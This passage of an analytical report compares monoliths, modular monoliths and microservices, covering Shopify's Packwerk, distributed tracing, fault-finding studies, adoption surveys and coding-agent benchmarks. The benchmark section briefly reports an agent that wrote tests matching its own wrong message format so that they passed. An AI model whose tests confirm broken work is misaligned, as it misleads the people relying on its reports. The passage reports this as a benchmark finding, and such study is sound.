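The gain in reads came mostly from shared processor capacity and little from lower call overhead. In the nine-unit edition, every service had a quarter of a core. Five of the twelve kinds of read in the test went to the accounts service, which used up its quarter while the others had capacity to spare. In the merged program, a busy module could use what the idle ones left, the same pooling that helped Segment. In Fagbola's measurements, the five separate services together used about 0.53 of a core during the test, while the merged program used 0.96, or 1.8 times as much, and needed about a fifth less processor time for each read. Giving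 the accounts service a larger share might therefore have achieved part of the gain without a merger, but Fagbola tested the services only at a quarter of a core each.

After the merger, a crash stopped more of the system, but customers could post transactions again sooner. Fagbola killed a program five times in each edition while clients were posting transactions. Killing the merged program stopped all five modules for about 17 seconds. When Fagbola killed the separate transactions service, the accounts and users services kept answering, but customers could not post transactions for about 58 seconds, because the replacement had only a quarter of a core to start with. Neither edition lost a confirmed transaction. A second copy of the merged program would prevent most of these interruptions for about $36 a month, which is more than the $9 to $20 that the merger saves.

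The study tested one platform in an emulation of Amazon's cloud on a single computer. Messages between services did not cross a real network, so response times would differ in production, and the ratios between the editions are more reliable than the absolute figures.

Some of the merged edition's problems produced no error message. When the developers first ran it, the program did not restrict requests to the data of the bank that had sent them, so they added a start-up check for this. Fagbola later inserted 16 faults on purpose. The edition's own checks caught 10, tests that compared the program's behaviour with a correct version caught another five, and the last went undetected. One of the five switched off a permission check in the transactions module, which let a user with no role read something that the program should have refused to show. No check prevents one module's code from using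 another's internals, and the developers keep to those boundaries by convention.

### How boundaries erode

Conventions of this kind tend to weaken as a program grows. One example is a Ruby program of more than 2.8 million lines at Shopify, which makes software for online merchants. In Ruby, any code can normally use any class. In 2017, Shopify's developers sorted the files into folders called components, one for each area of commerce, such as orders or delivery. Shopify later described the boundaries between them as a "social contract" that people could easily break.

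According to Shopify, there were 37 components by 2020, and each depended on more than half of the others. Many of the dependencies were circular. If the basket uses payment, payment uses the catalogue and the catalogue uses the basket, a change to any one of them can break the other two, and nobody can understand or test one alone. A developer who bypasses a boundary between components saves time that day but makes more work for whoever changes the code later.

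Shopify's engineers considered dividing the program into microservices but decided against it, because a badly designed interface would still be badly designed and its calls would now also cross a network. They did split off two parts for other reasons. The pages shown to shoppers only read data and get far more traffic than the merchants' own tools, so they needed to scale separately. The engineers also moved the storage of credit card numbers into its own service, because such data should not pass through the rest of the system.

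For everything else they built Packwerk, a checking tool they released in 2020. Each part of the code, called a package, has a file that lists the other packages it may use. Packwerk reads the source code without running it, finds the names of classes and works out which package defines each one. If the online shop's payment code mentions a basket class and the payment package's list doesn't include the basket package, the check fails before the change reaches the main program. An old program already contains many violations, so Packwerk can record the existing ones in a "todo" file and reject only new ones.

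In *A Packwerk Retrospective* (2024), the Shopify team that built the tool reports that the todo files kept growing as developers added features. The team then spent many months trying to isolate one package completely, choosing the most basic code in the program, which should have depended on nothing else. When they had removed the last violation, they found a bug that left old entries in the todo file. Hardly anyone had noticed it in the years since the release, so they concluded that they were probably the first users to finish such a file. The package still could not run alone, because Packwerk can't detect code that the program loads in certain other ways.

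Some of the boundaries were also in the wrong place. Developers had put a class called "shop billing settings" in the billing package because of its name, but the class also recorded whether a shop was fraudulent, which the program has to check for every request. Working through the todo file wouldn't have fixed this, because the package list itself was wrong, so the team moved the class to the base of the program. Packwerk can enforce a division, but it can't check whether the division meets Parnas's criterion or any other.

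In the conference talk *The Myth of the Modular Monolith*, Uchitelle (2024), a senior Shopify engineer, counts more than 90 todo files that nobody was making a concerted effort to clear. Uchitelle also describes how developers get around the check. Some give another package only the number of a customer's record instead of the record itself, which passes the check but makes the program load the same record from the database twice. Others copy code into their own package, and the copies diverge, as Segment's libraries did.

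Uchitelle blames the erosion on companies that reward new features more than maintenance, and expects the same trouble in microservices. That is plausible, but the evidence comes mostly from very large, old Ruby programs, where boundaries are hardest to enforce. Packwerk has also had some success at Shopify, keeping new dependencies out of the program's base layer.

Spring (2022) introduced a similar tool for Java, called Spring Modulith. Java can hide some code from other packages, but its compiler doesn't prevent every illegal reference between modules. According to Spring's *Verifying Application Module Structure*, the tool reports an error if modules depend on one another in a circle or if code refers to another module's internal packages. Developers can also list the modules that each module may use. The check runs with a program's ordinary tests, so developers see a violation as quickly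 as any other test failure. Teams can first rearrange an existing program's files and then fix the violations one at a time, as JetBrains (2026) recommends, without the rewriting that Service Weaver required. But Spring Modulith provides only logical boundaries and does not distribute the modules among processes.

### End state or stage

Practitioners disagree about whether a modular monolith should be the final design. Fagbola cites Su and Li's review of 64 sources, which found that some present it as an alternative to microservices and others as a step towards them. GitLab plans tools that would let it run and deploy parts of its monolith separately. In 2020, Shopify was restructuring several smaller programs and intended to split some of them into services and keep others whole. One of its teams had also used Packwerk's list of violations to guide the move of the shipping code into a service.

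Large Ruby programs have mostly continued to run as single units. Uchitelle names GitHub, Gusto, Zendesk and Doximity as other companies that adopted the style, and in September 2024 knew of none that deployed part of its monolith separately while keeping it in the same code base. Shopify's main program had by then been divided into components for seven years and still ran as one unit. The modular monolith can therefore last as a way to run software, but the boundaries in the code are less stable. A company would need those boundaries to split the program later. The developers who most want to split it are often those whose modules have become the most entangled.

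Philip Müller, Packwerk's original author, wrote in 2020 that every large architectural change he had seen ended up incomplete. He advised developers to choose the method that would be most useful to them if left unfinished. Shopify drew boundaries through its whole main program at once, so every file had a responsible team even though almost no boundary was complete. In some other programs, Shopify's developers moved small, cleanly separated parts out one by one, which gave them good examples to follow but left a large remainder without structure.

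## Whether divided systems are easier to understand and inspect

Dividing a program can make each part easier to understand but the whole harder to follow. Developers at Google named clear interfaces as one of their reasons for splitting applications. With a clear interface, a developer can work on the online shop's basket without reading the payment code. But when the shop charges a customer the wrong amount, someone has to find out what the catalogue, basket and payment code did together.

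### One part and the whole

Suppose the shop has 100,000 lines of code and the basket accounts for 5,000. In an unstructured monolith, a developer tracing why a basket's contents changed may have to search all 100,000 lines, because any of them could have made the change. If the basket is a service that owns its data, the developer can start with its 5,000 lines and a list of the requests it accepts. A monolith with enforced module boundaries gives much of the same benefit.

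Understanding the whole also requires knowing how the parts interact. A system of *n* services has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs, so 140 services have 9,730. Normally, few of these pairs interact. Segment's 140 services each took events from a queue that one router filled, so they had little reason to call each other. Huye, Shkuro and Sambasivan (2023), in *Lifting the veil on Meta's microservice architecture*, counted 393,622 links among 18,500 services at Meta, about 0.1 percent of the 342 million possible when each direction is counted separately.

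A complete list of links isn't enough to predict what the system will do, because the result can depend on the order of events. In *Fault Analysis and Debugging of Microservice Systems* (2018), Zhou, Peng and colleagues describe a fault that depends on timing in TrainTicket, a ticket-booking system they built for research. When a customer cancels a booking, the payment service and the cancellation service both set the same value in a database, and neither waits for the other. If they finish in the wrong order, the value is wrong. A developer could read either service's code without noticing the fault. Threads in a monolith can cause the same fault, but ordinary function calls run in the order the programmer wrote them.

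### What a boundary offers an inspector

Requests to a shop's basket service arrive as messages, so the shop can log each one with its sender, contents and answer. The owner can list which services may call the basket service and which data it may read. A tester can run the service alone, send it requests and check the answers.

Each of these methods has gaps. Services that share a database can affect each other without exchanging a message, as the two in TrainTicket did. A list of permissions shows what the catalogue could have read, but not what it did read. A log records the basket's answer, but not the reasons for it. An inspector can look for those reasons in the code of ordinary software, but finding them in an AI model is much harder.

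### Following one request

Logs from separate services are hard to combine, because each service handles many customers' requests at once. Distributed tracing connects the records that belong to one request:

1. When a customer's checkout request arrives, software at the front of the shop gives it a unique number.
2. Each service that works on the request copies the number into every message it sends to other services.
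3. Each service records when messages arrived and left, along with the number and the call that caused them.
4. A central program gathers the records, groups those with the same number and links each call to its caller.
5. A viewer draws the calls as nested bars, whose lengths show how long each one took.

In one of TrainTicket's faults, VIP customers who cancelled were refunded too little. Developers who read plain logs saw a low refund rate in the food service and suspected it. A trace of the same cancellation showed every service involved, including one that supplied a general refund rate as low as 36 percent, which brought the developers closer to the cause.

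Tracing normally records messages between services but not most of what happens inside them. Eaton, Stewart and colleagues explain in *Distributed Latency Profiling through Critical Path Tracing* that a single service in Google Search may call a few dozen others but can have 100 times as many important internal parts. Recording all of them for every request would add too much overhead, so operators trace only a sample. To study the slowest 1 percent of requests in an experiment that covers 1 percent of users, they have to trace about 10,000 requests for each example they find, and they may need 10,000 or more examples to locate the cause of a slowdown.

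Google reduces this overhead by keeping only the critical path, the steps that delayed the answer. If payment calls the basket and the fraud check at the same moment, and they take 20 and 5 milliseconds, only the basket is on the critical path, so a faster fraud check would not help the customer. Google's programming frameworks record these steps automatically, because each component declares which inputs it needs. The method works the same way for components in one process and for services on different machines. An inspector therefore doesn't need physical boundaries to get a detailed trace, as long as the components call each other in a standard way.

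### Meta's changing services

Meta's services ran as more than 12 million copies in December 2022, and no central group planned how they fitted together. Over 22 months, teams introduced 180,000 new service names and retired 89.7 percent of them. Much of this turnover came from a platform that gave each hosted machine-learning model its own service name. Huye and colleagues counted 7,400 services after leaving out that platform and one other unusual system. Of the ordinary services they observed over the 22 months, 40 percent existed throughout, and 7.7 percent disappeared within a week. An old map of these services would still be useful, but engineers couldn't rely on its details.

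A map also does not show how much each service does. The median service at Meta offered one function that other services could call, while the main front end, a single program that predates the company's adoption of microservices, offered 11,359.

Huye and colleagues also analysed 6.5 million traces from one day, covering advertising, notifications and the ranking of items such as posts. They could not predict the size or shape of a whole trace from the first function the request called. Individual steps were more regular, and between 72 and 82 percent of the functions that called other services used the same set of callees more than half the time. An engineer can therefore learn what a service usually calls without being able to predict the path of a whole request.

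The traces were also incomplete. Some branches stopped early because a service had reached its recording limit or had no tracing software, or because records got lost. In the ranking traces, 80 percent of the call paths that reached the third level were cut off there. The average depth of these traces was 2.3, so most were too short for this to matter, but the long paths that an engineer would most need help with were the most likely to be cut off.

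Published traces from Alibaba have similar gaps. DOCC Lab, a research group at Tufts University, reports that discarding every inconsistent trace would leave only 58 percent of the 2021 data and 86 percent of the 2022 data. Its repair tool raises these shares to 84 and 99 percent.

### How long people take to find faults

Zhou and colleagues interviewed 16 engineers from 12 companies about 13 systems, each with at least 50 microservices. The engineers described 22 faults they had dealt with. Ten came from interactions between services, seven from the code of a single service and five from settings in the environment.

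According to the paper's summary, faults that involved one service took an average of 9.5 hours to find and fix, compared with 20 hours for two services, 40 for three and 48 for more than three. The times listed for the individual faults average about 8, 20, 40 and 41 hours, so the increase seems to stop at three services. The engineers estimated these times and checked them with colleagues and against their records. The single-service faults also include simple ones, such as a price in the wrong format, so the difference isn't only due to the number of services.

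Zhou and colleagues then reproduced the faults in TrainTicket, which had 41 services, and asked six graduate students who knew the system to fix them. They compared three debugging methods, with a different student using each method on a given fault. The ten interaction faults took an average of 5.8 hours to fix with plain logs, 4.2 with searchable logs and charts, and 3.0 when students also had traces. The seven faults inside single services took an average of 1.3 hours with plain logs alone, so interaction faults took more than twice as long even with traces.

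No student solved either of two faults in the environment, even with traces. In one, two programs had conflicting memory limits. Traces probably helped little because they record calls, not settings. The study has no monolithic version of TrainTicket, so it can't show how long the same students would have needed to find comparable faults in a single program.

### Experiments on comprehension

Simhandl, Paulweber and Zdun (2023) make the most direct comparison in *Developer's Cognitive Effort Maintaining Monoliths vs. Microservices*. They randomly gave 42 people either a monolithic or a microservice version of the same trading system, asked them to find a feature and change the code, and tracked their eye movements. Those with the monolith performed significantly better. The groups also differed significantly in the time and visual effort they needed to find the feature. Those with microservices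 more often worked from the bottom up, piecing the system together from details instead of starting with an idea of where the feature should be.

Finding a feature requires searching the whole system, so this experiment mostly tests the task that division should make harder. It doesn't measure what a team gains by maintaining one small service for years.

Other experiments compare ways of designing services. In *How Do Microservice API Patterns Impact Understandability?*, Bogner, Wójcik and Zimmermann (2024) asked 65 students and professionals questions about example interfaces. In one pair, a failed login returned either a bare error code or the same code with a short explanation. Five of the six recommended designs helped people answer faster or more accurately, though mostly only slightly. In an earlier experiment by Bogner, Wagner and Zimmermann (2019), 69 students extended a service-based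 system. Those whose version followed recommended patterns were 12 percent more efficient on average, but the difference was statistically significant in only one of three tasks. A well-designed interface seems to help a little, but neither experiment included a monolith for comparison.

### AI tools on divided code

AI models now do much of this reading and repairing. A coding agent is a program in which a language model searches code, edits it and runs tests. Small services might suit these agents because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once. *LLM Agents for Generating Microservice-based Applications*, a 2025 paper, found that agents did better when they generated code in smaller pieces.

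Changes that cross repository boundaries are harder for coding agents. *CrossSWE* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) collected 171 real changes that work only if the agent edits two or more code repositories. In one, a login program had to keep several cookies as a list, and a second program had to send each cookie separately. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol completed 58.5 percent of the tasks. When it had to change only one of two repositories, though it could still read both, it completed 64.6 percent. The most common cause of its failures was a mismatch between the repositories.

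If success on each side were independent, the agent would complete both sides only 42 percent of the time (0.646²), and the gap would be larger than six points. Apparently, an agent that can handle one side of a task can often handle the other.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *WideSWE*, gave agents 120 tasks without telling them which repositories needed changes. The best combination, OpenAI's Codex program with GPT-5.6, completed 42.5 percent, though it got at least one repository right in 83 percent. In 38 percent of its failures it had overlooked a necessary change. For 89 of the tasks, Wang and colleagues also ran the agent separately in each repository that needed work:

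| Tasks completed | All repositories together | One repository at a time |
|---|---|---|
| 29 bug fixes | 34.5% | 44.8% |
| 60 new features | 43.3% | 31.7% |
| All 89 | 40.4% | 36.0% |

Working on one repository at a time mainly helped the agent avoid leaving work out, while seeing all the repositories let it check how related code behaved and copy that behaviour. The two approaches differed by only four tasks overall, and working separately took about three times as many requests to the model. In one failure, the agent gave a sender and a receiver the same wrong message format and wrote tests that expected it, so the tests passed. This is a risk whenever the same developer or agent writes both sides and the tests.

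Repositories differ from services, since one repository can hold many services and a monolith can use code from several repositories. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization*, tested agents on microservices that were running. They slowed down seven systems on purpose, for example by making services exchange too many small messages, and asked agents to restore the speed. The best of nine combinations of agent and model scored an average of 42 out of 100. An agent would get that score if a change had raised the response time from 100 milliseconds to 200 and the agent reduced it to 158. None of the combinations used a model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. The agents most often failed by making valid changes that did not speed up the system as a whole, because they had not found the real bottleneck.

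Models have done better at naming the cause of a fault. *Cloud-OpsBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on recorded faults. The best accuracy was 78 percent on Google's Online Boutique and 68 percent on TrainTicket, which has more services but also differs in other ways. In about 30 percent of cases, GPT-5 named the right cause without collecting all the evidence needed to confirm it, so an engineer would still have to check the answer before acting on it.

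### A missing comparison

People who value interfaces as points of inspection and people who worry about interactions are often asking different questions. An auditor can get a good answer from permissions and logs about whether the catalogue could have read card numbers, and separate processes make that answer more reliable. An engineer who wants to know whether a new discount will break refunds has to understand several services together, and evidence from both people and AI agents suggests that this causes most of the difficulty. But nearly all of that evidence comes from systems that developers had already divided, so it doesn't show that interactions would be easier to understand inside one program.

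To separate the two, researchers would have to put the same fault into a modular monolith and a microservice version of the same code, give both good tracing, and time how long people who know the system well take to find it. They could give coding agents the same tasks. None of these studies ran such an experiment. The core-banking platform that Fagbola described would suit one, because its two editions run the same service code, one as nine units and the other as three.

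## How often companies reverse course, and how much is fashion

Practitioners often cite the reversals at Prime Video, Segment and Istio, but three cases can't show how often companies merge their microservices back together. Researchers have mostly studied moves from monoliths to microservices. In October 2026, Fagbola listed earlier studies of both architectures, and only one dealt with moves back to a monolith. That study reviewed published accounts and did not measure how often such moves happen. Fagbola's literature search was not systematic, so it may have missed others. Surveys of adoption are easier to find, but most of their respondents were still using microservices.

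### Surveys of companies that stayed

*Microservices Migration in Industry* (Fritzsch, Bogner and colleagues, 2019) draws on interviews about 14 systems with 16 software professionals from ten companies, all based in Germany. The researchers found them through inquiries to companies and their own contacts, and accepted only people who had helped to build a microservice system. The study's table lists ten systems as still migrating at the end of 2018, three as finished, and one as built with microservices from the start. It lists no reversals, but most of the companies had not yet got far enough to reverse anything.

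In one program for managing faults in cars, a change to one service sometimes meant adapting two or three others, a problem that often leads companies to merge services. An architect who worked on the program blamed the way the developers had divided it into services.

Nogueira and colleagues first approached researchers who had written about microservices, but few took part. They then recruited respondents through social media, students and former colleagues. They received 83 answers over two rounds of the survey and dropped 30 from people who did not use microservices. Anyone whose company had completely returned to a monolith would have been among those 30.

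A larger survey has the same gap. In February 2020, O'Reilly, which sells technical books and courses, surveyed its mailing-list readers and received 1,502 responses. O'Reilly's *Microservices Everywhere* reports that 92 percent had at least some success with microservices and 55 percent were at least "mostly successful", but under 10 percent claimed complete success. These must be percentages of users, because O'Reilly's *Microservices Adoption in 2020* reports that just over 23 percent of organisations did not use microservices. Adoption was also often partial. According to BetaNews' *Microservices take off as businesses taste their success*, 77 percent had adopted microservices, but only 29 percent were building or migrating most of their systems that way.

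Counting only current users makes success look more common than it is. If 100 companies adopt microservices, 25 give them up and 69 of the rest report some success, then 92 percent of current users report some success. Among all 100 adopters the figure is 69 percent, assuming that the 25 consider their attempt a failure.

The O'Reilly figures give a rough upper limit on complete abandonment. Even if every organisation in the 23 percent had once used microservices and given them up, only 23 percent of all organisations that had ever adopted them would have abandoned them. The true share was probably much lower, because many organisations in that group had presumably never tried microservices. This limit applies only to O'Reilly's readers in early 2020, when 15 percent of the organisations were just starting with microservices and only 28 percent had used them for three years or more. It also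 leaves out companies that merged some services and kept the rest.

### Why Kubernetes use is a poor substitute

Some authors estimate the popularity of microservices from the use of Kubernetes, which many more surveys cover. Nuthalapati cites a survey in which 80 percent of respondents used Kubernetes in production as a sign that "microservices-oriented deployments" are becoming more common. But Kubernetes also runs monoliths, and microservices don't require it. *Survey reveals the opportunities and realities of microservices* reports that fewer than 40 percent of the 866 people O'Reilly surveyed about microservices in 2018 used Kubernetes.

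*State of Cloud Native Development Q1 2026* (2026) covers 2,792 backend developers, who write the parts of applications that run on servers. In the previous 12 months, 39 percent of them had used microservices and 27 percent had used Kubernetes. The market research company SlashData produced the report with the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which oversees Kubernetes.

SlashData also reports a "lift" of 1.39 between Kubernetes and microservices, which means the share of developers who use both is 1.39 times what it would be if the choices were independent. That share is 1.39 × 0.27 × 0.39, or about 14.6 percent, which is 54 percent of Kubernetes users and 38 percent of microservice users. Counting Kubernetes users instead would therefore miss about 62 percent of microservice users, and almost half of the people counted would not have reported using microservices.

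Some of this mismatch may come from developers who don't know what their software runs on. Many companies have internal platforms that start containers automatically, and SlashData points out that a developer may use Kubernetes through such a platform without reporting it. The result also depends heavily on who answers the survey. The 80 percent that Nuthalapati cites comes from CNCF's own annual survey, which probably attracts many people who already use the foundation's software.

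### A fall from 46 to 39 percent

Six months earlier, more backend developers had reported using microservices, according to SlashData's *State of Cloud Native Development Q3 2025* (2025).

| Used in the previous 12 months | Mid-2025 | Early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microservices | 46% | 39% |
| Kubernetes | 28% | 27% |
| Observability tools | 28% | 21% |
| Event-driven architecture | 27% | 21% |
| Remote procedure calls | 15% | 17% |
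| Service meshes | 8% | 11% |

If the fall in the first row were real, about one in seven users would have stopped within half a year. With samples this large, chance alone would rarely produce a seven-point difference. But the other rows don't fit a mass return to monoliths. Observability tools, which help engineers see what a running system is doing, are useful for monoliths too, yet their reported use fell just as much. Service meshes make sense mainly for applications with many services, and their use rose.

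SlashData suspects that developers increasingly work through platforms that hide the technology from them. That would explain a fall in reported Kubernetes use better than a fall in microservices, but Kubernetes use hardly changed, so the cause remains unclear. The reports compare totals and don't follow individual companies, so they can't show whether any of them merged services.

### The 42 percent

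Several websites give a precise figure for reversals. Wondrasek (2026), in *The Great Microservices Consolidation*, writes that 42 percent of organisations that adopted microservices are merging them into larger units, and attributes the figure to the 2025 annual survey by the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF). TianPan.co's *The Great Microservices Reckoning* repeats the figure and says it comes from CNCF's own data.

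The 42 percent figure has no traceable origin. Wondrasek dates the survey to autumn 2024 but presents a fall in service mesh use up to the third quarter of 2025 as part of the same data, which a 2024 survey could not have measured. The service mesh numbers match SlashData's, so the article combines at least two surveys under one name. SlashData's reports list the technologies that backend developers use and give no figure for merging services. The 42 percent should not count as evidence until someone produces the survey question and the answers behind it.

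Even if the 42 percent figure were accurate, it would mean less than the headlines suggest, because in TianPan.co's version it covers organisations that have merged "at least some services". A company that combined two of its 200 services would count, even though it would still have 199 and might later split another.

### The four published reversals

The study that Fagbola lists is *From Microservice to Monolith*, by Su, Li and Taibi (2024). They searched four academic databases for papers that mention microservices, monoliths and some word for returning or rebuilding. After removing duplicates they had 295 papers, one of which was relevant. A Google search with the same terms returned 198 results, and they kept 22. They found nine more articles by following up the companies named in those results, for a total of 32 texts. They also looked at eight forum discussions, which contained nothing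 useful.

These texts described only four cases: Prime Video, Segment, Istio and InVision, a company that made software for designers. Su and colleagues sorted the reasons into five groups:

| Reason | Cases | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | all four | running the services cost more than they were worth |
| Complexity | Istio, Segment, InVision | too many repositories, languages or versions to manage |
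| Scalability | Istio, Prime Video, Segment | separate scaling brought little, reached a limit or needed constant adjustment |
| Performance | Segment | one blocked destination delayed the others |
| Organisation | Istio, InVision | the services did not suit the people responsible for them |

InVision is the clearest example of the last reason. The small team that looked after its older software ended up with services spread across many repositories, databases and programming languages, which was a burden for one team but might have suited several.

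The evidence for performance is weaker. Su and colleagues quote Segment's Alexandra Noonan on blocked queues, but she was explaining why Segment originally moved from a monolith to microservices. The separate queues later had delays of their own, so performance may have contributed to the merger, but the quotation isn't evidence of that.

None of the four texts calls the result a modular monolith. At least three of the cases concern only part of a company's software, so "going back to a monolith" overstates what most of these companies did. Segment kept microservices elsewhere, Prime Video changed one tool, and Istio's developers merged the control plane of a product.

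Su and colleagues also write that such reversals have become more frequent, but they counted articles rather than reversals. The number of articles rose sharply in 2023, the year of the Prime Video post, and ten of the articles were about the Prime Video tool.

### Four cases fit almost any rate

The number of well-known reversals depends on how many companies reverse and how many of those reversals become known. Suppose 10,000 companies have adopted microservices, a share *r* of them go back, and a share *q* of those write about it and attract attention. The public then hears of 10,000 × *r* × *q* cases.

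| Companies that reverse (*r*) | Number | Share that become known (*q*) | Known cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 4% | 4 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 0.4% | 4 |
| 40% | 4,000 | 0.1% | 4 |

All the numbers are invented, but each row is plausible. Most companies never publish an account of their architecture, and Su and colleagues say their review may have missed cases partly because of confidentiality. Estimating *r* from four posts requires knowing *q*, which nobody has measured.

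For the same reason, a growing number of posts doesn't show that reversals are becoming more common. If the popularity of Prime Video's post encouraged ten other companies to describe mergers they had finished years before, *q* would rise while *r* stayed the same.

### Who benefits from each story

Much of the evidence for microservices comes from organisations that gain when companies adopt them. Cloud providers charge for running the services, and vendors such as Atlassian sell tools for managing them. O'Reilly publishes books on building them, and subscribers to its mailing lists are probably more interested in new methods than the average developer. The figures may still be accurate, but these organisations have little reason to ask former users what went wrong.

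Reversals get attention because they surprise people. Prime Video's merger made news, but a company that adopted microservices in 2018 and has been fairly content since has nothing new to report. Writers also select which results to present. Wondrasek cites one company that cut its monthly cloud bill from $18,000 to $2,400 by returning to a monolith, and another that went from 25 services to five and saved 82 percent. Su and colleagues noticed that the accounts they collected described only improvements after the merger. That is a little too strong, since Noonan does name some disadvantages for Segment, but a company whose merger failed would be even less likely to write about it.

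These biases work in opposite directions, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel out. The first mostly affects surveys and the second case studies, so a reader can conclude from the surveys that almost everyone is satisfied and from the case studies that almost everyone is leaving.

### Evidence for fashion

One explanation for swings in both directions is that companies follow fashion, adopting an architecture because others have, whether or not it suits their software. *From Monolithic Systems to Microservices* (Auer, Lenarduzzi and colleagues, 2019) cites two earlier studies as evidence that some companies rebuild their systems "just to follow the current trend", but doesn't give a number. In the interviews by Fritzsch and colleagues, the architect of the car-fault program said that the customer had not chosen microservices very rationally.

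That is one system out of 14, and the architect worked for the supplier, not the customer. That customer also wanted a program that was easier to maintain and that several suppliers could work on. Other customers had pressing reasons. One, for example, needed six months to put a significant change to its old program into operation.

People may also understate the influence of fashion, because few managers like to admit that it influenced an expensive project. When Nogueira and colleagues asked why companies had migrated, 81 percent of respondents chose easier maintenance from a list, 79 percent better scaling and 75 percent independent deployment. Advocates of microservices promise these same benefits, so we can't tell from the answers which companies needed them and which had only read about them.

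Individual developers may follow a trend for their own reasons. In "résumé-driven development", they choose a technology because it will look good in their next job application. The term began as a half-joking complaint, according to *Resist the Hype! Practical Recommendations to Cope With Résumé-Driven Development* (2023). As far as they knew, Fritzsch, Wyrich and colleagues were the first to study it systematically, in *Résumé-Driven Development* (2021). In mid-2020 they advertised a questionnaire through a German online magazine, social networks, companies and university mailing lists, and received 591 valid answers, about 90 percent of them from Germany. Of the respondents, 558 answered as developers or students and 130 as people who hire, and some answered as both.

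Among the developers and students, 82 percent believed that using trending technologies at work made them more attractive to employers. Among those who hire, about 60 percent agreed that trends influenced their job advertisements. But when asked which applicants generally suited their team better, 39 percent chose those with experience in established technologies, only 20 percent chose those with experience in trending ones, and the rest chose neither. Developers may therefore overestimate how much a fashionable project helps them get hired.

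The study lists microservices among its examples of trending technologies, but it doesn't report how many people had chosen them, or any other technology, to improve their résumés. Its participants were also volunteers, and developers annoyed by hype may have been more likely to take part. The study shows that many people have a motive to prefer fashionable technology, but not how often that motive determines a company's architecture.

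Forecasts may have added to the pressure to adopt microservices. IDC, a market research company, predicted that 90 percent of applications would use them by 2022. That seems too high, given that fewer than half of backend developers in SlashData's 2025 and 2026 surveys reported working with microservices, although the surveys count developers rather than applications. An excessive forecast doesn't prove that fashion was at work, since IDC may have underestimated the costs. But reading that nearly everyone is about to adopt microservices gives a manager a reason to adopt them that is unrelated to the company's own software.

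### Evidence for cost and size

The opposing view is that companies respond to real changes in their costs, workload and number of employees. Rented servers and containers made it much cheaper to run many services, so it was reasonable for more companies to try this after 2010. The published reversals also fit this view, since engineers at Prime Video, Segment and Istio each named a problem that merging services removed, though they chose which reasons to publish.

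*Beyond the Hype* (2026), a study from Tampere University, reaches a similar view from 51 academic and industry sources. Microservices proved ineffective in several organisations that lacked either a mature platform for running them or a suitable team structure. The study did not select its sources systematically, and it shares their biases.

Service meshes are another example. Their use among backend developers fell from 18 percent in 2023 to 8 percent in 2025. SlashData suggests that one reason is the extra processor time they need, but also that other tools had taken over some of their functions and that platform teams now run them where developers don't see them.

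The number of services in a system depends less on team size than one might expect. In the 2018 interviews, the systems ranged from one with 60 services and 20 people, not counting the customer's own staff, to one with ten services and about 175 people. One team of seven had built nine services and planned to add more teams, while another team of seven had built six and expected to process very large amounts of data. Both were preparing for growth, which may have been sensible, or they may have been influenced by companies that had already grown.

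Fashion and cost can also act together. Auer and colleagues found that earlier studies left it unclear when a company should move to microservices. When engineers can't calculate which architecture will be cheaper, it is natural to copy a successful company. Some companies later find that the architecture they copied costs them more than the alternative. Fashion would then explain much of the adoption, and cost most of the reversals.

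### How researchers could separate the two

To measure the rate of reversal, researchers would have to choose a group of companies before knowing what became of them, then record each year how many services each one runs. Deployment records would be better than questionnaires, since developers don't always know what their software runs on. The researchers would also need to keep companies in the study after they stopped using microservices, and report separately how many merged a few services and how many returned to a single program.

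The same records could test the two explanations if they also included the number of engineers, the infrastructure bill and the load. If cost and size matter most, companies should merge services after layoffs, price rises or changes in workload, and otherwise keep them separate. If fashion matters most, companies with very different costs should merge services at about the same time, soon after a well-known post or a change in the skills listed in job advertisements.

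A price change would be an especially good test of whether companies reverse course because of cost or fashion. If a cloud provider raised its charge for each step of a job, only companies that pay for many steps would have a new reason to merge their services. If only those companies then did so, that would be strong evidence that cost matters. If many companies merged their services after a famous post, the reason would be harder to identify, because a post reaches both groups at once and can also contain real information. An engineer who reads about Prime Video's bill, checks their own company's and finds the same problem has been influenced by a trend but is still deciding on cost. To tell such companies from imitators, researchers would need to know whether they had measured anything first. Auer and colleagues recommend that companies compare figures such as response time, downtime and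 the cost per million requests before they rebuild a system.

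## Where AI systems have been divided and where they have been merged

AI developers face similar choices, but "dividing" an AI system can mean three things. Suppose the online shop wants an assistant that answers customers by phone. Its developers can divide abilities among models, so that one model transcribes speech and another writes the answers. They can divide a task among several copies of one model, so that one copy looks up a delivery while another reads the refund rules. Such a group is a multi-agent system if each copy has its own context (the text it can take into account) and the copies exchange messages. The developers can also spread one large model over several processors if it doesn't fit in the memory of one.

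Drexler's comprehensive AI services would divide abilities among many systems. Running one general model on thousands of processors, or in thousands of copies, does not by itself move a company towards that division.

### ChatGPT's voice: three models, then one, then two

In the original voice mode of OpenAI's ChatGPT, one model transcribed the user's speech, a second wrote a reply, and a third read the reply aloud. OpenAI's *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024) reports average response times of 2.8 seconds when GPT-3.5 wrote the reply and 5.4 seconds when GPT-4 did. GPT-4o, the new model it announced, took in and produced sound directly, and responded in 320 milliseconds on average and 232 at best.

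Remote calls can account for very little of the old delay, because a few hand-offs at about half a millisecond each add only a millisecond or two. Running the models one after another took most of the time. Replacing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 in the same chain added 2.6 seconds. GPT-4o was also a faster model than its predecessor, so the merger probably caused only part of the improvement.

Quality was the other reason for merging. The text model had received only a transcript, which left out tone of voice and background noise, and its replies couldn't include laughter or singing.

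In July 2026, OpenAI divided the system again, but in a different place. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) describes a voice model that listens and speaks at the same time and passes harder questions to a reasoning model, at first GPT-5.5. Uberti and Malkani (2026), in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI*, explain how the two work together:

1. When a conversation starts, a server opens a session with GPT-5.5 and gives it the initial context, so that it is ready before any question arrives.
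2. The voice model processes sound continuously and decides many times per second whether to speak, listen, interrupt or use a tool.
3. If a question needs a web search or longer reasoning, the system sends it to GPT-5.5 through a remote procedure call that doesn't make the voice model wait.
4. The voice model keeps talking with the user and works the result into the conversation when it arrives.

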